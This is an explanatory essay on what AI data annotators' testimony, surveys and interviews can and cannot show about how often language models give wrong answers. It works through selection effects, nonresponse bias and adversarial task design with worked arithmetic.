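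Miceli and colleagues based their method on a set of 100 questions that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Marx believed that only workers could fully describe the conditions they endured. Between 2023 and 2025, the researchers recruited 25 data workers from ten countries and paid them €35 an hour, about what a new academic researcher earns in Germany. Each worker or group chose a question, received training in research methods, interviewed co-workers and decided how to present the results. The workers produced 21 works, including podcasts, comics and written reports. Three content moderators employed by Telus Digital in Germany adapted Marx's questions and made a podcast. They used pseudonyms and distorted their voices because they had signed strict nondisclosure agreements.

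With this method, a worker who questions colleagues in their own language over two or three months can learn things they would not tell a reporter in a short interview. But the method doesn't produce a random sample and was not designed to. Every recruit had to be involved in organising workers in some way, partly because experienced organisers know how to handle the risks. Using the 25 to estimate how common a complaint is among data workers would therefore repeat the mistake about the cardiologists.

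Miceli and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. Nondisclosure agreements limited what the workers could do with their findings. The organisers sometimes had to intervene in the structure or editing of a piece, and worried that this diluted the worker's voice. The project is politically committed to opposing exploitation in the AI industry. One participant's support for neoliberal economic policies made the organisers ask whether they had assumed that workers would share their politics.

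### Whether authority over conditions extends to error rates

Workers' inquiry and standpoint theory both provide little direct support for inferring a failure rate. The expertise that Miceli and colleagues attribute to workers concerns "their own labor conditions and workplace struggles", and the works they describe deal with wage theft, insecurity, psychological harm and violence against women. A worker knows from experience that her vendor withheld her wages, but she doesn't experience a model's failure rate that way, because it is a proportion of millions of answers, nearly all of which went to other people. *What Knowers Know Well* (Wylie, 2011) uses standpoint theory to explain an advance in knowledge, but its case, a 1999 report on discrimination against women in science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also concerns conditions at work.

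Judging answers is a rater's job, so it is reasonable to argue that her expertise covers the answers as well as the pay. Miceli and colleagues cite a suggestion that workers' inquiry could help to audit AI systems "from within". This argument is convincing only for the answers that a rater sees and has the knowledge to judge.

Wylie's 2003 paper describes factory workers near the Mexican border who know intimately how managers use work discipline to extract more profit from them. These workers may not have the information to explain why capital moved the factory there from West Virginia, or why it might move on to Indonesia. Similarly, a rater sees only one stage of production. She knows that she had too little time to check an answer, but may have no idea whether the developer later discarded her rating, compared it with four others or trained a model on it.

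Demanding numbers can also be unfair to people who have none. In *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) interviewed 75 technologists, including researchers, developers and activists. He found that ethical concerns gained legitimacy when people put them in quantitative or automated form, while concerns based on personal experience often did not. He still calls documenting disparities in AI crucial in some ways, and gives the example of the Gender Shades project, which tested how facial recognition systems performed by gender and skin type and was later cited in testimony to the US Congress. His findings are a good reason not to dismiss a rater for lacking numbers, although her experience alone can't show how common a problem is.

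### Extension, evidence and authority

How much we can learn about a model from a rater's verdict also depends on what the developer asked her to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play when a developer trains a model on their preferences.

In the role he calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers who described InstructGPT in 2022 wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. When a rater in this role marks an answer as bad, she may mean only that it breaks a guideline, and the answer could still be true. If she thinks the guidelines are foolish, she might also distrust a model that follows them perfectly.

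In the evidence role, annotators supply independent evidence of, for example, whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places factual accuracy here and gives the example of whether a model is right about the dose of a medicine. Evidence about facts typically requires credentials, such as expertise or first-hand knowledge. The AI Overviews rater who had no medical training lacked the background to provide the evidence her job called for, so her opinion that the health answers were wrong would be worth much less than a doctor's.

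In the authority role, annotators decide how a model should behave because of whom they represent. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks this role suits political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. But he finds it implausible that a lone annotator has this authority, which would require a random or representative group and probably the developer's consent. This authority is a right to decide, unlike the epistemic authority that Miceli and colleagues defend, which is closer to Coyne's evidence role.

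The history graduate's complaint involves two of these roles. The model's refusal to answer his questions is a fact, and he was as well placed as anyone to observe it. Whether a model should answer such questions is the kind of issue Coyne would give to a representative group.

Developers often leave the annotator's role unclear. Coyne notes that the InstructGPT instructions asked annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's. Annotators working from instructions like these may reject answers for different reasons, so a count of their rejections may combine different kinds of error.

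### What annotators can and cannot observe

An annotator sees the answers on her screen, the guidelines and the time limit, and she knows how much training she received. If she stays on a project for months, she may notice whether the answers are improving. She can also see how her colleagues work, so her reports of careless checking are valuable. Her knowledge of all these matters is firsthand, and an outsider would need a strong reason to overrule her.

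A rater sees much less of what happens after her work is done. The history graduate had the impression that nobody at Google cared about the refusals, but a team he had never heard of might have been working on the problem. It is also hard for a rater to confirm or refute Google's statement that ratings do not directly alter its models. She usually cannot see which version of the model she is rating, what filters the developer will add before release, or how the answers on other projects compare with those on hers.

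Above all, an annotator cannot see what share of users' questions resemble the ones she receives. The contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily come closest to knowing this, because they read real users' prompts. If one of them tallied the errors she saw, her count could be good evidence of how often the model fails in deployment, provided she could recognise the errors and OpenAI had chosen the conversations at random.

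## Who answers surveys and who speaks to reporters

Publishing a tally like that would break most nondisclosure agreements, so the public mostly has only annotators' opinions. Two 2025 surveys collected these from far more people than any reporter has interviewed. A union that wants annotators as members ran one with an advocacy group, and a company that sells annotators' work paid for the other.

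### Two surveys of US annotators

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through worker networks. Of the 160 people who answered, 15 also gave interviews averaging about an hour. The consultancy Oxford Economics ran the other survey for Scale AI's *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), emailing a random selection of US annotators on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Answering was voluntary and anonymous, and the 30 or so questions took nine or ten minutes. Oxford Economics dropped people who contradicted themselves, gave the same response throughout or skipped more than 5% of the questions, which left 914 respondents.

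| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to July 2025 | October 2025 |
| Respondents | 160 workers from 28 vendors | 914 Outlier contributors |
| Recruitment | Social media and worker networks | Email to a random selection |
| Number invited | Unknowable | Unpublished |
| Main subjects | Pay, waiting, time limits, training, mental health, fears about AI | Background, motives, use of earnings, flexible hours, career hopes |
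| Sponsor's interest | Gaining members and better conditions | Attracting workers and showing that the industry benefits them |

Many of the union's respondents were poor. Their median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% received any pay for waiting. Of the 69% who had to meet an average estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A Telus worker described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could be three hours long. Only 15% called their training highly effective, and 36% called it ineffective. In the same survey, 74% were concerned about AI's part in spreading disinformation. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other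 people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

Scale AI's annotators seem much more cheerful. Of these annotators, 94% said income drew them to the work, 91% said flexibility did, and 69% cited a passion for or interest in the AI industry. Three-quarters hoped to use their new skills in future AI or technology jobs, and half expected to be working in AI or a related field in five to ten years. Oxford Economics published no figures on hourly pay, unpaid waiting or the quality of the training.

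The two surveys' findings conflict less than they seem to. The union's respondents also valued flexible hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. The surveys also reached different workers. About four-fifths of the union's respondents were employees of vendors, while Oxford Economics surveyed only freelancers on one platform, nearly a quarter of whom had a full-time job elsewhere. Oxford Economics asked what had drawn people to the work, but not what they thought of the models once they had seen them. A person can take a job out of passion for AI and later decide that the models are unreliable.

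The union's report contains some careless arithmetic. According to its summary, 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. In the breakdown, 20% said this happened very often, 26% often and 37% sometimes, which adds up to 83%. Another 13% answered "never", so someone probably subtracted 13 from 100, which included the 4% who gave none of these answers. "Regularly" is also a strong word for "sometimes", which meant at least once a month; 46% received such tasks several times a week or more. Other slips understate the workers' problems. The summary gives the share who worry about meeting their financial responsibilities as 86%, but the breakdown adds up to 89%, and the report describes the 31% who had experienced a suspension as "nearly a quarter". The mistakes therefore look like haste rather than deliberate exaggeration. Scale AI's report also has a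 small inconsistency, giving the share who most valued fitting the work around another job or their studies as 74% in the text and 77% in the charts.

### The missing question

Neither survey's sponsor published how often respondents think the models are wrong, and no other published survey of annotators appears to ask this. The closest is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 3,187 US users of Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research and other online tasks. Each person answered six questions about AI and automation on a seven-point scale. Their average answer measures how favourably they view AI, but two people with the same average could have very different ideas of how often AI makes mistakes.

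A better question would be, "Of the last 20 answers you rated, how many contained a false statement?" Scale AI could ask a random selection of its annotators, as it did with questions about their hobbies and savings. The union might also benefit from asking, since a high number would support its argument that bad conditions lead to bad AI. Some annotators might refuse to answer because of their nondisclosure agreements, but the public would still learn more about the models from a rough count from several hundred people than from knowing that 74% are concerned about disinformation.

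### Who takes the work and who stays

A survey of annotators reaches only people who took the job. Someone who thinks AI is immoral or useless is less likely to apply, so annotators as a group may view AI more favourably than other people from the start. Beck and colleagues found a hint of this by accident. A week after their survey, they invited all 3,187 respondents to a paid task checking figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Only 1,230 took part, so the researchers filled the remaining places with Prolific users who had not taken the survey. These newcomers performed much like the survey respondents who viewed AI more favourably, for example accepting wrong figures at a similar rate.

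The survey respondents matched the US adult population in age, sex and ethnicity. The newcomers had simply signed up for the task, as annotators usually do, so they may be more like the ordinary workforce. But nobody asked them what they thought of AI, and they could have performed that way for other reasons.

Some people with no fondness for AI become annotators because they need the work. Bianet describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find anything better. Katya, the former journalist who enjoyed her work for Mercor, had moved into content marketing and then lost that work to ChatGPT. People in her position may have a reason to resent AI before they start annotating, unrelated to the mistakes it makes.

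Annotators also leave quickly. The median respondent to the union's survey had been with their employer for a year, and only 21% had stayed for more than three. The worker who wrote in The Spinoff about 18 months of training generative AI stopped late one night, partway through another unpaid training session, after finding it impossible even to read the instructions. A survey of current staff would miss this person, and an email to a platform's contributors probably would too. But people who have left have less to fear from speaking out. Distrust can therefore be less common among current annotators, and more common among those who write about the work, than among everyone who has done it.

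Not everyone who distrusts the models can afford to leave. A researcher quoted by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) said that annotators who depend on the work for most of their income often feel they have no choice about which projects to accept. Of the union's respondents, 45% had no other job. Vendors also remove people by suspending them. Of the 31% who had been suspended, 88% received no pay during the suspension, and a former Outlier worker was suspended for three months, apparently because of an automated flag. The raters who remain will be better judges of answers if vendors suspend careless raters more often, and worse judges if vendors suspend careful raters for being slow.

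### Who answers a survey

People who answer a voluntary survey may differ from those who ignore it. Suppose 1,000 annotators are invited and 250 of them (25%) distrust the models. If 40% of those 250 respond but only 10% of the other 750 do, the survey gets 100 responses from annotators who distrust the models and 75 from the rest. The survey would then show 57% distrust, more than twice the true share.

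The same arithmetic works backwards if we use odds. Let k be the response ratio, meaning how many times more readily distrusters answer than other people do. In the example, k is 4. The true odds of distrust are 25 to 75, or 1 to 3, and the survey shows odds of 4 to 3. In general, the survey's odds are k times the true odds, so anyone who knew k could recover the true share. If d is the true share and s is the share in the survey,

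d = s / (s + k × (1 − s)).

We can apply this to the 74% of the union's respondents who were concerned about disinformation, remembering that this concern is not the same as thinking that models often get facts wrong. With a k of 4, the formula gives 0.74 / (0.74 + 4 × 0.26), or 42%. Other values of k give very different results:

| How readily concerned workers answer, compared with others | True share if the survey shows 74% |
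|---|---|
| A quarter as readily | 92% |
| Half as readily | 85% |
| Equally readily | 74% |
| Twice as readily | 59% |
| Four times as readily | 42% |
| Ten times as readily | 22% |

Nobody knows k for this survey, so the result has to be a range. If k lies between a quarter and 4, between 42% and 92% of annotators share the concern. That range is wide, but for fewer than half of annotators to be concerned, the concerned ones would have to be nearly three times as likely to answer as the rest. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 160 people would be only about seven percentage points, but it covers only chance variation in who is sampled. Differences in who chooses to answer could matter far more here.

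There are good reasons to think k was above 1 in the union's survey. People who have a grievance or fear that AI will take their jobs have more reason to spend time on a questionnaire about working conditions. Recruitment through worker networks reaches people who are already organised or know someone who is. Those networks are growing. Dachwitz (2026), in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte*, reports on a new initiative, Data Workers United, that aims to connect data workers worldwide and support them in labour disputes. A survey that spread through such a network would quickly reach dissatisfied workers, but might never reach someone who rates answers for ten hours a week, likes the work and belongs to no online group.

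Other influences lower k. The most frightened workers may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially when they have signed a nondisclosure agreement and can't afford to lose the job. Some annotators have too little free time for unpaid questionnaires. Most of these influences would have been weaker in a survey from a union than in one from a platform that controls people's access to work. For example, an Outlier contributor who thinks the models are terrible might wonder who would read her answers if the platform sent the survey.

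The same correction applies to Scale AI's figures. If people with a passion for AI were twice as likely to answer as others, they would make up 53% of those invited, compared with 69% of those who answered. If they were half as likely, they would make up 82% of those invited. Choosing whom to email at random kept Scale AI from picking its favourites and meant the sample didn't depend on who happened to see a post, but it doesn't correct for differences between people who answered and people who didn't.

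A published response rate would let readers calculate a range for the true figure among everyone invited, even if nothing were known about the people who didn't answer. Suppose that 39% of those invited answer, which is the rate Beck and colleagues had for their paid task, and that 74% of those who answer are concerned. The true figure is 29% (0.39 × 74%) if none of the other 61% are concerned, and 90% if all of them are. With a response rate of 90%, the range is 67% to 77%, and with a rate of 5%, it is 4% to 99%. Oxford Economics must know how many invitations it sent, so it could easily publish its response rate. The union cannot, because nobody knows how many annotators saw its posts.

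Survey researchers often try to correct the problem with weights. In a talk to data scientists, Eckman (2025), who worked on the Prolific study, presented a diagram in which traits such as age, sex and social status affect both whether people take part in labelling and which labels they choose. Her remedy is to count some people's labels more than others', so that the group matches the population. The same method could correct an opinion survey. Suppose 80% of respondents are vendors' employees and 20% are freelancers, and that 80% of the employees and 50% of the freelancers are concerned. Overall, 74% of respondents are concerned. If freelancers actually make up 80% of the workforce, weighting lowers that figure to 56%.

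Weighting requires knowing what the workforce looks like, and there is no census of annotators. It also can't correct for differences within a group. If the employees who answered are angrier than those who didn't, weighting employees to their correct share of the workforce will still overstate how angry they are. A more direct approach would be to choose some non-respondents at random, pay them well and ask them the same questions. A large gap between their answers and the original respondents' would give an estimate of k.

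### Who speaks to a reporter

Speaking to a reporter takes more nerve than filling in an anonymous form. It also adds another round of selection, and the effects of the rounds multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of people who consider annotation work distrust AI. If distrusters are half as likely as others to take the job, they make up 25% of new annotators. If they are then three-quarters as likely to stay, their share falls to 20%. If those who stay are four times as likely as their coworkers to answer a survey, they make up 50% of respondents. If distrusting respondents are also three times as likely as the rest to agree to an interview, they make up 75% of interviewees. Distrust could therefore be rarer among annotators than among other people and still dominate what the public hears from them.

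The union's 15 interviewees went through all these stages, since they came from the respondents who had said they were willing to talk. Only some agreed to the use of their full names, including Krista Pawloski, who nearly marked a racial slur as harmless. She is also one of the annotators in the Guardian's November article, so a reader should not count her twice. MozFest's *Krista M Pawloski* (2023), a speaker's biography from a technology festival, describes her as a facilitator at Turkopticon, an organisation run by Mechanical Turk workers that campaigns for better conditions on the site. Corvaglia (2025) interviewed her in a podcast episode, *Behind the AI Curtain*, as an activist who had done data work since 2008. A reporter who wants an articulate annotator willing to give her name will find Pawloski much more easily than someone who has never spoken in public.

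Contented annotators are less interesting to interview, and some don't want to complain. The Guardian's September article, which the sociologist Casilli quotes, spends half a sentence on some GlobalLogic raters who were simply thankful to have work as the job market got worse. The next quotation comes from a rater who thought colleagues were underpaid for building a model "the world doesn't need", and who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal.

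That fear also keeps critics quiet. Katya and most of the other workers in 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. GlobalLogic raters who campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union have alleged retaliation for speaking out. Ambition may also keep workers quiet. Half of Scale AI's respondents hoped for a career in AI or a related field, and telling a newspaper that the industry's products don't work is unlikely to help them get a job.

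Most private-sector employers in the United States, not only AI firms, use agreements that restrict what workers may disclose or criticise, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark*. Beginning in 2019, three states barred firms from using these agreements to silence workers about unlawful conduct, and strengthened protection against retaliation. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by the economists Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, found that firms' average ratings on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers, then fell by about 5%. The laws presumably did not make the firms worse places to work, so workers' silence had kept the earlier ratings too high.

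A 5% fall is modest, and the figure can't be applied directly to annotators. The laws covered unlawful conduct, whereas an annotator's agreement may cover everything she sees on a project, so lifting it might release much more information. But a worker has a stronger motive to warn others about harassment than about a chatbot that gets dates wrong. The study does show that silence made the reviews too favorable, because the people holding back were those with bad news. An earlier study of Glassdoor, *What's the Inside Scoop?* (Sockin and Sojourner, 2023), found that negative information was the most useful kind to job seekers and the riskiest for workers to provide, and that fear of retaliation discouraged people from posting it.

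Grievances make distrust look more common than it is, while secrecy and fear make it look rarer. These biases may not cancel out.

### Whether a grievance discredits a report

Many annotators who speak out are angry about their pay, with good reason, and a company could raise this in response. Their anger matters when estimating how common distrust is, but it doesn't show that a particular report is false. The credibility of a report depends on whether an angry person would be likely to make it even if it weren't true.

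Suppose an angry rater who sees a real fault in a model has a 50% chance of telling a reporter, and a 5% chance of inventing the fault if it doesn't exist. Her report has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the fault. If a contented rater has a 5% chance of reporting the real fault and a 0.1% chance of inventing it, her report has a ratio of 50. The contented rater's report is stronger evidence, but she rarely makes one, and her silence is very weak evidence against the fault because she would probably have stayed silent either way. If we ignored everyone with a grievance, we would lose most of the true reports along with the false ones.

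Investors seem to find negative news from inside companies informative. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, studied press coverage after states weakened nondisclosure agreements about misconduct. Coverage of the affected firms increased, mostly in articles on legal issues and corporate social responsibility, and became significantly more negative. Share prices also reacted more strongly to these articles, which suggests that investors didn't dismiss them as the complaints of bitter employees. This reaction doesn't prove that the stories were true, and the study didn't concern the accuracy of a product.

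A worker's grievance matters least when someone else can check the worker's claim. For example, written instructions or other raters could confirm or refute Andrew Lauzon's account of being told to ask Gemini, whatever he, as a union member, thinks of GlobalLogic. Workers' complaints about tasks outside their expertise already have some outside support. AWU-CWA and TechEquity cite a December 2024 TechCrunch article, which reported that Google had stopped encouraging Gemini's raters to skip specialised answers they weren't qualified to judge, and instead wanted them to rate the parts they understood.

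An evaluator can accurately report what a model said and still misjudge it. The Arkansas evaluator who objected to the advice about ginkgo had no obvious reason to invent such an obscure answer, so the model probably gave it. Her view that the answer was "completely false" is much more doubtful, because it conflicts with medical guidelines. That doubt has nothing to do with her feelings about her employer, since a well-paid evaluator could have made the same mistake.

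Grievances do more damage to estimates and general verdicts. A statement such as "these models are unreliable" is hard to check, and resentment can affect which answers a rater remembers. A rater who has seen 1,000 answers, 50 of them bad, may vividly remember 20 of the bad ones and almost none of the rest. Her honest account can then make the model sound much worse than it is. An annotator who hopes for a job at the developer may forget the 50 bad answers and, just as honestly, make the model sound better than it is.

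Pawloski was campaigning for better treatment of data workers, but her story about the slur is more credible than most because she admitted that she had almost made a bad mistake through carelessness. Her story makes it quite believable that annotators sometimes mislabel racist tweets, but it doesn't show how often they do, or how many of those labels a developer later corrects.

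## Which model outputs annotators see

Even an annotator with no grievance, a perfect memory and no nondisclosure agreement can report only on the answers she was shown, and these are rarely a random sample of what users see. A developer pays for each judgment and learns little when an annotator confirms that a model knows the capital of France, so it has good reason to send her prompts on which the model may fail. *Models in the Loop* (2021), an experiment in which online workers wrote questions for a model to answer, treats a higher model error rate as a better result because earlier research had found that questions written to fool a model made better training data.

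### How outputs reach annotators

Adversarial tasks are the clearest case. On its recruitment page *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance*, Outlier invites people to write prompts that will "stump the AI model" and questions that neither AIs nor average humans can answer. The history graduate was also trying to stump a model when it refused to answer his questions about the Palestinian people.

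Some of the best-known tests of AI models select questions in the same way. Experts wrote the 2,500 very difficult academic questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). The organisers tried every proposed question on leading models and rejected those the models answered correctly. The same models scored over 90% on MMLU, an older academic test, but did badly on the new one, partly because its questions were harder and partly because the organisers had removed the ones the models could answer.

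Developers can also choose which outputs people check based on how uncertain a program is about them. Google's guide for developers, *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, recommends that human raters check the labels from safety classifiers that have uncertain scores. These classifiers automatically label answers as, for example, hateful or harmless. Suppose a classifier labels 950 answers with 99% confidence and 50 with 60% confidence, and these figures are accurate. It will get about 30 of the 1,000 labels wrong, or 3%. Raters who see only the 50 uncertain labels will find about 20 wrong, so the classifier will seem to them to fail 40% of the time.

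Disagreement between models can have an even stronger effect. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, annotators ranked two answers to each prompt from two different models, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A developer learns nothing from comparing identical answers, so it might keep only the prompts on which the models disagree. If each of these prompts has a single right answer, at least one answer in each pair must be wrong, so at least half of the answers annotators see would be false, however rarely the models disagree.

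Meta also made the prompts more complex as Llama 3 improved, to target areas where it lagged. An annotator on a project like this could see the same share of bad answers for a year while the model got much better. Suppose the model fails on 40% of this month's prompts and, after more training, on only 10% of them. If the developer then switches to harder prompts on which the model fails 40% of the time, the annotator will still see bad answers to 40% of the prompts.

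Some of the answers annotators see come from versions the public never uses. Kirn Gill, who rates Google's search results for the vendor Telus, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and shows him the results side by side. Google presumably keeps the better version, so half the results Gill sees may never reach the public. The GlobalLogic rater who spoke of "crazy stuff" in AI Overviews likewise thought it probably never went out to the public.

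Users help select conversations when they press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may then train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. OpenAI does not say there whether annotators read these conversations, but if they do, they may see a lot of failures. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of conversations, and users press thumbs-down after 10% of the failures and 1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 conversations, they will flag 5 failures and 9 or 10 others. Someone who reads only the flagged conversations will see failures in about a third of them.

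Annotators also affect which outputs they see by skipping tasks. In the union's survey, more than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because the time limit was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. If the model tended to do worse on these tasks, skipping them would make it look better than it was. The 2024 rule that Gemini's raters should no longer skip specialised prompts, which Android Authority also reported, probably had the opposite effect. A rater who knew no coding or maths would have had to rate harder tasks, even if Gemini hadn't changed.

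### Tasks that end when the model fails

Some adversarial tasks end when the model first fails. Everyone who completes one has seen exactly one failure, however reliable the model is, so the number of completed tasks can't be used to estimate the failure rate, but the number of attempts per task can. If the model fails each attempt independently with probability p, an annotator needs 1/p attempts on average to complete a task. Completing ten tasks, and so submitting ten failures, would take about 20 attempts with a model that fails half the time and about 500 with one that fails 2% of the time.

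She can estimate p by dividing the number of model failures she finds by her number of attempts, as long as she includes the tasks she never completed. Suppose she breaks the model on the sixth attempt in one task, the eleventh in the next and the third in another, then runs out of time on a fourth task after 20 attempts. Her estimate is 3 failures in 40 attempts, or 7.5%. If she leaves out the fourth task, the estimate doubles to 15%.

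The former Outlier worker who had two hours to break a model would have received nothing for that fourth task, so a record of paid work would omit it. Two hours without a failure are good evidence that a model is robust, at least against that worker's prompts. But the worker saw them as two hours of lost wages and complained about the pressure of watching the timer run down. Tasks that should improve a worker's opinion of the model are therefore also the most likely to make the worker hate the job.

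*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) describes a task of this kind and reports the number of attempts. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a short passage and wrote a statement about it that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. A language model then labeled the statement as one of the three. The job ended when the model got one wrong or the worker ran out of tries, and the worker earned a bonus if other people confirmed the error. In the first round, the model's label differed from the writer's for 30% of the statements, but the researchers could confirm an error for only 18%. People paid for failures have a reason to see them where there are none, so an unchecked count from such a task is likely to be too high.

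The model in that first round got about 9% of the questions wrong on SNLI, an established test of the same skill. Workers trying to fool it succeeded with 18% of their statements. It got every question wrong on the new test, because the researchers built that test only from confirmed failures.

Nie and colleagues then trained stronger models and repeated the exercise. In the second round, confirmed errors fell to 8% of statements and the average number of attempts rose from 3.4 to 6.4. Some of the extra attempts may be due to the researchers raising the limit from five to ten, but the lower error rate shows that the models had become harder to fool. Someone who read only the statements that had fooled a model could not have noticed this improvement.

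The difficulty of fooling a model can also be measured in time instead of attempts. For *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), annotators asked a model questions about pictures and took about five tries and four minutes to find one that fooled it. By 2026, the worker who wrote stumpers for Mercor had a target of three and a half hours for each. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, since a stumper may require professional knowledge and a lot of checking. Still, if an expert needs an afternoon to find one question that fools a model, a steady supply of such failures is poor evidence that the model fails often.

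### Project Lily and samples of real conversations

A random sample of users' conversations would avoid most of these distortions. OpenAI's Project Lily, which uses real ChatGPT prompts, seems closest to one. But real prompts can still be unrepresentative, and OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how it chooses them. On a help page, OpenAI says only that it may send "select portions of content" to outside companies for annotation and safety purposes.

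According to the same page, OpenAI does not use temporary chats to improve its models, and reviewers who work on model performance do not see conversations from people who have opted out. By default, the company also excludes conversations in its workspaces for businesses, universities and healthcare organisations. If doctors ask ChatGPT their hardest questions at work, Lily's contractors will probably not see those questions.

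The contractors narrow the sample further. Cox reports that they choose tasks from a dashboard and that their instructions require them to escalate any that contain personal information or raise safety concerns. A contractor who prefers short, simple prompts will see different ChatGPT outputs from a colleague who enjoys checking long legal questions.

Even when the prompt is real, the answer may not be the one the user received. *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026) describes contractors rating four answers to each prompt. If 5% of answers are bad and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the four is bad is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. A contractor could therefore truthfully say that she finds something wrong with nearly one prompt in five, even though a user, who typically gets one answer, has only a 5% chance of a bad one.

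A low score on Project Lily may not mean that an answer is false. Miranda reports that contractors mark at least three passages in each answer as good or bad, then score the whole answer from 1 (unusable) to 7 (hardly any room for improvement). The guidelines list using too many emojis as a fault. The documents Cox saw also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. An average score would combine all of these with accuracy, so estimating how often ChatGPT is wrong would require a separate count of false answers.

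According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic also has people read some real conversations from users who switch on a setting that allows it, and Google tells Gemini's users that humans review some saved chats. People who agree to share their chats may ask different questions from people who don't, so even a random sample of the shared chats could give the wrong failure rate for everyone else.

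### Converting an annotator's failure rate into a user's

Suppose a model fails on 2% of ordinary prompts and 40% of hard ones, and 70% of the prompts in an annotator's queue are hard. The share of failures she sees is

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 2% = 28.6%.

If only 5% of a user's prompts are hard, the share he sees is

0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%.

The annotator sees failures more than seven times as often as the user, although they have the same model and neither has miscounted.

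With enough information, she could convert her rate into his. She would sort the prompts into types and work out the failure rate for each type (f₁, f₂ and so on). She would then multiply each rate by that type's share of the prompts that users send (u₁, u₂ and so on) and add up the results:

deployment failure rate = u₁ × f₁ + u₂ × f₂ + …

If she counts 280 failures on 700 hard prompts and 6 on 300 ordinary ones, the formula gives 5% × 280/700 + 95% × 6/300 = 3.9%.

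Nearly half of that estimate comes from six failures on ordinary prompts. If she had by chance seen ten, the estimate would have been 5.2%. When her queue is full of hard prompts, she learns least about the ordinary ones, which are the most common kind in actual use.

Besides a careful tally, the calculation requires knowing what share of users' prompts belongs to each type. An annotator usually doesn't know this, but the developer can find out by examining its own traffic. The hard prompts in her queue must also resemble the hard prompts that users send, because the model may fail far more often on prompts written by people hired to stump it. She must also have rated the same version of the model that users have. The calculation can't cover a type of prompt that never appears in her queue, so a person who rates only medical answers can't work out how well the model does arithmetic.

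A listener who hears only that the model failed on 28.6% of an annotator's prompts can conclude very little about how often it will fail on his own. Suppose he knows that 70% of her prompts and 5% of his are hard, and assumes that the model does at least as badly on hard prompts as on ordinary ones. His failure rate could still be anywhere from about 2%, if all the failures she saw were on hard prompts, to 28.6%, if the model fails equally often on both types.

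### The clinician's illusion

Doctors have the same difficulty with their patients, which the psychologists Patricia and Jacob Cohen called the "clinician's illusion" in 1984. *The Clinician's Illusion* (2014), a blog post by a trainee clinical psychologist, also discusses it. Clinicians and researchers disagreed about the long-term outlook for people with schizophrenia, alcoholism or opiate addiction. The Cohens thought this was partly because the two groups were studying different people. Clinicians see people who are ill now, and the longer an illness lasts, the more likely a clinician is to come across it. Researchers tend to study samples that are closer to everyone who ever falls ill.

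The effect can be large. Suppose 100 people develop an illness every year. Ninety recover after a month and ten stay ill for ten years. On a typical day, about 7 or 8 people have the short form (90 × 1/12) and 100 have the long form (10 × 10). If one doctor treats them all, 93% of her patients have the long form, although it affects only 10% of the people who fall ill. She may be right about every patient, but she would be wrong to tell someone who fell ill yesterday that he will probably be ill for ten years.

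An annotator who sees a 28.6% failure rate at work makes the same mistake if she tells her aunt to expect that rate when asking for recipes. Hard prompts are overrepresented in her queue, just as patients with long illnesses are overrepresented in a clinic.

The doctor can correct her figures more easily than the annotator can. She can ask her patients when they fell ill, estimate how long each form of the illness lasts and give the long cases less weight. The annotator would need to know how likely each prompt was to enter her queue, which depends on decisions her employer may not know about. But if she is working on an adversarial task, she at least knows that somebody wants her to see failures, and she may already allow for that when she talks to her family. A reporter could ask her what kind of tasks her opinion is based on.

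### What selected failures can still show

Failures that someone deliberately looked for are still real, and they can show what kinds of mistake a model makes. Nie and colleagues asked their workers to explain why each statement had fooled the model, and had a linguist classify examples of the errors. This helped the researchers see what to fix, which a failure rate alone would not have done. One passage described the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the model failed to infer that another person had "laid waste" to him. The worker suspected that the model had not learned the phrase.

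Searching for failures is also the better method when they are rare but severe. According to Cox, ChatGPT has more than 900 million users. If each sent one prompt a week and one answer in a million were dangerous, about 900 people would receive a dangerous answer every week. A random sample of 1,000 answers would have a 99.9% chance of containing none. An annotator who knows where to look might find one in an afternoon, and her warning would be useful despite the low failure rate.

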